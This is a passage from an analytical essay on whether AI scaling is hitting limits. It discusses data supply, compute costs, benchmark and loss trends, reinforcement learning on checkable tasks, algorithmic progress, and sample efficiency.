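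The independence assumption thus fails in at least two ways. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts, while self-correction makes them easier, because a worker who can notice and undo a mistake does not have to be right every time. An agent writing software can run the program and fix what breaks, but a robot can't undo a hole drilled in the wrong place. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. One of their results also fits Hochreiter's case for other network designs. Qwen3-Next, which combines the transformer's attention with a form of recurrent memory, outperformed larger models that rely on attention alone.

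### Could evidence refute the scaling hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law as compute increases. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak version, since the loss might stop falling as compute grows, as many critics expect. But they find the weak version uninteresting on its own, because nobody spends billions just to lower the loss.

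The strong version is the one investors and researchers care about, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it unfalsifiable in its present form because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks some ability, a supporter can always reply that the next one may have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also draw on work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of measurement. In arithmetic, for example, the jump disappeared when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

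The formula for long tasks shows how such a jump can arise. With an accuracy of 95% per step, a model completes a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Tests of the whole task can therefore show a sudden jump even when accuracy per step improves gradually. The jump is real for a customer who needs the whole task done, but it is predictable from the accuracy per step. That weakens the argument of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin a little. They demand exact advance predictions of which abilities will emerge, and a forecast of task length is at least a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. It doesn't resolve their deeper worry that nobody knows which tests measure a general ability in a machine.

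Testing the weak version has also become harder. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders therefore cannot place those models on a scaling curve. The companies could, but they have little reason to publish disappointing results.

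The same standard applies to the opposite claim, that scaling is over. This claim is testable if it means that loss will be higher than a published curve predicts at a stated amount of compute. Without a quantity and a date, it is as hard to refute as the promise that the next model will be different.

### How much text is left

The table above assumes that developers can keep finding text. Its last row requires 41 trillion tokens, and leading models already train on tens of trillions. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, only about seven times the amount in that row. With the refitted constants, a developer who balanced model size and data would need all of it for a training run of about 3.6 × 10^28 operations. That is roughly 70 times the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs keep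 growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, developers would reach that size in less than three years, around 2028. This date falls within Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032, which Stanford HAI cites while cautioning that it holds only under certain assumptions. Developers who train small models on extra data, because small models are cheaper to run, would exhaust the text sooner.

Running out of new data would slow progress gradually rather than stop it at once. If the amount of data stayed fixed and all extra compute went into making the model bigger, the first tenfold rise in compute would still remove about 29% of the reducible loss, compared with 34% when data grows too. That difference might be hard to notice. The second tenfold rise would remove 18% of what was left, and the third 10%. By then nearly all the remaining reducible loss would be due to the shortage of data, and making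 the model bigger would help very little.

Developers can postpone a shortage of training data by going over the same text more than once, though the model eventually learns little from further passes. They can also use closed data, as Jason Weston said the leading companies already do to a significant extent. Stanford HAI reports that in May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for training, and that Meta was in talks with other publishers. New web text is becoming less attractive because, by one estimate, AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

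The most discussed substitute is synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems generate for training. Earlier studies found that models can deteriorate badly when synthetic text replaces human text, but later studies found that this does not happen if the training data still includes human text. Stanford HAI currently sees no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a lack of real data in pre-training. Mixing the two has made training five to ten times faster in some cases, but the finished models were no better than models trained on real data. Purely synthetic training has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. Synthetic examples have proved useful after pre-training, in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reasoning. Data therefore limits scaling in the narrow sense more than in the broad sense.

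Better selection of data may matter more than either. Stanford HAI's main example is OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing good text. Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, yet the AI Index calls the two models' results on several tests comparable. That description is generous, because the chapter's own chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, gives OLMo 3 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, which means the small model made three times as many errors. Its score is still remarkable for its size, and the formula doesn't predict it because the formula doesn't account for differences in the quality of tokens. Better data changes the constants A and B, and probably the exponents as well.

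### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of chips is less constrained than the supply of text. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of measure. Capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The data centres housing these chips could draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand.

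Growth has slowed since the rush after ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Total capacity is still rising quickly. It grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The record size for a single data centre has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to a June 2026 finding by Epoch AI.

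Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about five times a year, nearly twice as fast as the total stock of chips is now growing. Both trends cannot continue for long, because the largest run would take up an ever greater share of the world's chips. The largest runs still have some room to grow. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. On those figures, the whole stock at the end of 2025 could have done Grok 4's training in about a day, but other developers and more than a billion users need the same chips. If growth in training compute had to slow to that of the stock, the yearly fall in reducible loss would drop from about 25% to about 16%, even with the scaling law holding exactly.

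Money may well become the limit before chips do. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the operations in Grok 4's training run would cost about $700 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts. A run ten times larger would cost $7 billion at the same price and remove another third of the reducible loss. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but a company must first build the data centre, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, expansion depends on savings, lenders and shareholders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million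 in the whole of 2023.

Falling prices complicate any claim that compute has become unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A factory can therefore get last year's abilities for much less, though anyone who wants the next improvement faces rising costs.

### The AI100 panel's verdict

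In November 2026 the view that scaling is meeting its limits gained unusually broad support. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the third panel, whose twelve members included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The first takeaway listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", and that these constraints are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and compute at the time of use.

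In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports that the study's panel thinks scaling is nearing its limits because developers are running out of good unused data and the computing power behind the most advanced models has become too expensive. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also judges that AI "is not yet paying its way", which affects whether anyone will keep financing larger training runs.

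The panel's takeaway is a judgment about inputs rather than a challenge to the scaling laws, and it is milder than the headline about running out of road. On data, the arithmetic above largely supports it, though outsiders cannot see how much closed data the leading companies hold. On compute, the case is less clear. Whether a price is too high depends on what the buyer gets for it, and in the same month Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These firms evidently still think the next model is worth the money. They may be wrong, and they are spending other people's money, but it is hard to call compute unaffordable while its largest buyers are increasing their spending this quickly.

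Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk in which Wooldridge is to revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Experts who guessed too low once may do so again. Ord would object from the other direction, since he expects the gains from longer reasoning, which the panel is counting on, to run short as well. A laboratory pays for pre-training once, but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. The chip industry is adapting to this demand. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

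The panel's forecast only partly supports Hochreiter's argument. A shortage of data and money would push developers towards the smaller models and smarter algorithms he recommends. However, longer reasoning is still scaling in the broad sense, and it is too slow for controlling a robot arm.

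## Whether AI progress has slowed, and what has driven it

The AI100 panel, like many experts before it, said that scaling is nearing its limits. Many of the earlier forecasts are now old enough to compare with what followed. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on gwern.net, points out that the scaling laws already include diminishing returns, so only results worse than those laws predict would count as a break. Few of the forecasters compared results with the laws' predictions.

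### Forecasts of a plateau

Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that larger networks were not gaining real comprehension, that the scaling laws might not last, and that progress would require combining networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. He named no score or date, so his argument is hard to assess, but scores on standard tests kept rising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Marcus's proposed remedy has held up better than his claim of a wall, since leading models now write and run programs, which are symbolic tools, while they work on a problem. In April 2024 he argued that LLMs were reaching diminishing returns. Epoch AI later found that its index of general ability began rising 90% faster that same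 month.

In November 2024, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI's Orion was not much better at coding than GPT-4, that Google saw only incremental improvements to Gemini, and that Anthropic was late with a long-awaited Claude model (cited in Taipei Times, 2024). Sutskever told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the bigger-is-better approach had levelled off.

This reporting has held up well. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and in November 2026 it published figures confirming that its pre-training had improved slowly until that year. But AI as a whole kept improving. Within weeks of the reports, OpenAI announced o3's result on the original ARC puzzles. A year after them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, where GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scores 130.

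CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made one of the few numerical forecasts. It estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. It forecast that $1 billion would raise the share to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET may well have been right about the effect of size alone, but its curve was a poor guide to what people could do with AI because it left out such improvements.

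Some forecasts cannot be checked yet. In WIRED's *The AI Industry’s Scaling Obsession Is Headed for a Cliff*, Neil Thompson of MIT expected the gap between the largest models and smaller ones to start narrowing over the following five to ten years.

### Benchmark scores up to December 2026

Progress can look slower than it is when scores approach the highest a test allows. On MMLU, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, small gains compared with earlier ones. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly.

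Four newer tests started with far more room for scores to rise. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the successors to Chollet's original puzzles, and Epoch AI runs FrontierMath. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and the latest score on that index comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | What a model has to do | First score | Latest score |
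|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind puzzles made of coloured grids | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive games | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
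| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects as well as a human professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Most of this rise came after August 2025, when disappointment with GPT-5 revived talk of a plateau. The best models now score near the maximum on three of the four tests, so those tests can hardly detect a slowdown. The Remote Labor Index still can, because the best model falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. It is also the closest of the four to paid work, though all of its projects are digital.

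GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, so about 30 points came from the software around the model. The causes of progress within the model are no easier to separate. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits big bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

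### Two broader measures

Because single tests run out of room, Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b together, from the formula

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. Epoch then rescales the ability scores to give convenient numbers. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model doesn't have to take every test, because any subset of results is enough for an estimate.

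Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of them, the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. That may be because laboratories had not trained models for such conditions, or because Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

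Epoch warns against generalising. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is hard to check, including much industrial work.

METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon now grows about tenfold a year (doubling roughly every three and a half months), compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up, of 40% from October 2024, so the acceleration seems real, but its size is uncertain.

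Two reanalyses tested how reliable this measure is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that longer tasks are mostly proportionally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

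Neither measure shows any sign of a plateau. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What the loss figures reveal

Benchmarks measure a finished system, including everything that developers add after pre-training. The scaling laws concern only the loss, and for years the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ended this secrecy in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats pre-training as building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He regards progress in compression as the key to the whole course of AI.

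OpenAI measured its models' loss, which it reports as log-perplexity, on a fixed set of code from its own systems, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

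Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend.

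The slow period is good evidence for those who saw trouble in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The fall in 2026 is equally good evidence that pre-training had not reached its limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirming what he had argued all along.

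Both periods may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, solved the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, critics mistook one company's difficulties for a limit of scaling, and enthusiasts may now be mistaking its recovery for a new trend.

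Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, with no flat stretch like OpenAI's, and has probably fallen faster since, though less clearly. This favours gw's explanation. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve ends with three unreleased models. The newest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher ability score than Fable 5.2.

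The two companies' numbers are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39 if the word is a single token, but 0.69 per token if it is two tokens with a probability of 50% each. The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also concedes that its set of test code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

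The horizontal axis is a bigger drawback for testing whether the curve has broken. OpenAI plotted loss against date, but a scaling law predicts loss from compute. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, because only then could outsiders tell whether the models lie on the expected curve.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, partly filled this gap in December when he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. A company that reaches a lower loss without record amounts of compute is doing better than an old scaling law would predict, so if the curve has moved at all, it has moved in the opposite direction from what the critics expected.

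### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Loss leaves out much of what changed after 2024. Kaplan showed this by setting losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. These are some of his examples, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

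GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. With almost no improvement in prediction, o3 scored 22 points higher. Kaplan attributes gains of the second kind to reinforcement learning on a large scale. In its usual form for reasoning models, it works like this:

1. Developers give a pre-trained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests.
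2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of intermediate steps.
3. The program rewards each attempt, say with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts likelier and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Habits such as checking a result or starting again become more common because they lead to correct answers more often, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

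The procedure has its own diminishing returns. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, they have to find harder problems, which usually take longer attempts.

The model also learns very little from each attempt. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, so eight attempts of 10,000 tokens yield at most eight bits. In pre-training, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token, so 80,000 tokens of ordinary text yield roughly 100,000 bits. Ord has called reinforcement learning extremely inefficient on such grounds. The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, because most of the bits in ordinary text concern unneeded details of wording, while every bit of reward concerns success at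 the task. But it explains why developers pre-train first and then apply reinforcement learning to make better use of what the model has already learned.

For a while, spending on reinforcement learning could grow much faster than the total budget. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but if it takes half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of spending. There was no sign of this slowdown by early December 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's losses.

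### Longer reasoning and its price

The absence of a break also puzzles the optimists, since losses that fall seven times as fast might be expected to speed up everything else. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues proposed an explanation. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason for longer. If OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from this ability and its progress in 2026 came more from pre-training, the overall trend could stay straight while its causes changed. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

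Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^13 operations for a direct answer of 300 tokens, and a hundred times as many for 30,000 tokens of reasoning. The user also waits much longer, because the model produces tokens one after another.

Giving a model more attempts at a problem also brings diminishing returns. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k. This is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty, and reaching 99% takes 44. Without a way to recognise the correct answer, extra attempts help much less.

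Ord's main argument was that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from helping models make productive use of longer chains of thought. He thought it also improves answers of a fixed length, but not enough to drive AI progress. Since he also believed that the growth of pre-training compute had stalled, he expected further progress to come mainly from longer reasoning, which customers must pay for each time they use it.

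OpenAI's losses fit this account well until late 2025 and badly in 2026. No one has clearly refuted Ord's view of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's table compares finished models, and o3 both had more of this training than GPT-4o and reasons for longer, so the table can't separate the two effects. The cost of reasoning is less permanent than the argument suggests, because the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. But Ord is right that a customer with thousands of routine decisions an hour will feel this cost more than a mathematician with one hard problem.

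Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much AI progress comes from outside pre-training. Among models with equally good pre-training, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did at the overall frontier of these models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, roughly half of recent progress came from later training and better use of reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

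### Compute or better algorithms

Another way to divide the credit is between more compute and better algorithms, whatever the stage of training. The usual measure of algorithmic improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a fifth of the compute to match the old one's performance, the gain is fivefold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, by this measure, pre-training algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

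Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind this number. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and everything they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten in total. Because the gains overlapped, making all the changes from an LSTM to a modern transformer together gave a 7.9-fold improvement, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

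They found the missing progress by comparing models at different scales. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, because its loss falls more steeply as compute grows. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting Kaplan's balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total.

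The extrapolation is very long, since the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. The result also depends on the baseline, and the same innovations might show hardly any progress when measured against another design. Gundlach and colleagues used a traditional LSTM, Hochreiter's older design, and left out his newer xLSTM. Their result therefore explains why the LSTM lost to the transformer but is not evidence about the xLSTM.

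If they are right, compute and algorithms cannot take separate credit, because the best algorithms paid off only for those who had the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of this:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 100, doubling T alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400.

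The same paper offers another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computers to keep getting larger. If they had expected less compute, they might have found methods that work better at small scale. This possibility is close to what Hochreiter hopes for, and the historical record can't rule it out, since it can't show what they would have found.

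*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed while growth in training compute has not accelerated. METR guesses that the main cause was AI doing more of the research. Davidson considers this evidence against only the most extreme view of how much compute limits progress, because compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

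The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in late 2026, suspects a simpler cause. Each company's speed doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's doubling coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when agents were too weak to have helped much with research. Anthropic's may therefore be the same step, taken a year later. This would make the acceleration a one-time gain, whereas METR's explanation allows it to be self-reinforcing. The data are too sparse to show which account is right.

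### Axes and definitions

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI shows diminishing returns, and critics objected to his choice of axes. That objection applies to much of this debate. If a model's ability, in the formula behind the ECI, rises by one unit a year, its progress on that index is a straight line. Its chance of solving a problem that it starts out solving half the time goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 15 and then 7. Its odds of solving the same problem go from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which looks like rapid acceleration.

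Whether progress has slowed also depends on whether gains are measured per year, per operation or per dollar. If compute grows fivefold a year, a steady yearly gain means that the gain per operation is shrinking rapidly. AI can still gain remarkable new abilities while returns diminish in this sense. An Asia Times article, headlined with the claim that AI faces diminishing returns "like everything else", opens with an AI system disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. An investor should care about gains per dollar, someone planning for next year about gains per year, and a factory owner about whether the system does a particular job reliably enough at a price worth paying.

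Whether scaling has run its course also depends on how scaling is defined. If it means only bigger pre-training runs, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and long reasoning are new techniques, and those who said in 2024 that bigger runs would not be enough were right about OpenAI for more than a year. The modest compute behind the Claude models suggests that even the lower losses of 2026 may be due in large part to changes of method. In the broad sense, both techniques count as scaling, and no measure described here indicates that scaling of this kind has stopped working.

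Hochreiter could accept the first description and say that new techniques, rather than size, now drive progress. But these techniques build on the same large pre-trained models, mostly transformers, and the companies that scaled up furthest have used them most successfully. The techniques have made general models stronger without producing the variety of methods that his third phase requires.

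## Abilities that larger models are said to lack

The strongest version of the claim that scaling has run its course is that some abilities are out of reach for models of any size. Rising test scores do not settle whether this is true. Critics most often name learning from few examples, learning after deployment, understanding the physical world, and reasoning. For each ability, they need to explain why the same method would keep failing and say what result would prove them wrong.

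### Learning from few examples

Sutskever thinks neural networks are much worse than people at mastering a task from few examples (sample efficiency) and at applying what they have learned to situations unlike those examples (generalisation). He explained why in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when pre-training offered companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. Now, he says, the field is returning to research. Hochreiter describes the past similarly but expects industrial application to come next. Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, though he is sure it would make a difference. He also points out that earlier breakthroughs needed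 little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

Sutskever is puzzled that models do so well on hard tests and so much less well in ordinary use. His example is a coding assistant that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the tests on which they want good scores. He describes one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel expects the second to have the better career. Sutskever agrees, and says that models are like the first student, only more so.

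The analogy describes well how models acquire their skills, but it does not show that the problem is permanent. Ten thousand hours of practice in one subject may produce a narrow student, but the same practice in each of several hundred subjects might not. Patel himself suggested this remedy in the form of a wider range of training tasks.

Sutskever's most concrete suggestion is to use value functions in reinforcement learning. At present, a model may take thousands of steps before a program grades its solution, and the grade counts equally for every step. A value function, written V(s), grades the unfinished solution by estimating the final reward the model can expect from its current position s. If the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after a step, that step probably made success less likely, and training can discourage it at once. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows long before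 checkmate that something has gone wrong.

Patel cited a difficulty that DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model raises for value functions. So many paths are possible that a network may struggle to judge an unfinished one, and in programming a wrong idea can still lead to a right answer once the model backs out of it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he says the fundamental problem is generalisation, not a lack of value functions. Whatever value functions make possible "you can do without, just more slowly", so by his own account more compute could replace them. He has ideas about a learning principle that would improve generalisation but won't discuss them in public, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

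Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of fifteen, and leading models train on well over a hundred thousand times as many tokens. But people also inherit senses and instincts that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which may explain some of the difference. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement. However, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from little data, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. The argument is good but not decisive, because new skills can draw on old ones, as algebra draws on language and a sense of space. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

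Within days of the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling the current technology will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). This position is easier to defend than the claim that progress will stop, but it is also harder to test, because he did not name anything that a model without the missing element could never do.

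Hochreiter had made a similar complaint in *Toward a Broad AI* (2022). He called deep learning data-hungry and slow to adapt, and wrote that models in real use must adjust quickly to new customers, products and processes. Yet one of his most promising examples was CLIP, an OpenAI network that had learned to match images with text and could then sort images into categories without further examples. CLIP gained this ability by training on some 400 million pairs of images and text, so more data beforehand had reduced the number of examples needed later.

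To show that scale suffices, researchers would have to train models of increasing size by the same method and teach each one a skill invented after its training data ended, such as a new programming language. They would then count the examples each model needs to become as reliable as a person. If the count fell steadily towards the human figure as models grew, Sutskever would be wrong. The nearest existing evidence is ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions a model takes in an unfamiliar game with the number people need. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score counts against the view that current systems cannot pick up new rules quickly. But it is weak evidence about size alone, because the adapted software and reinforcement learning also contributed to it, and a small game has far fewer rules to learn than a trade.

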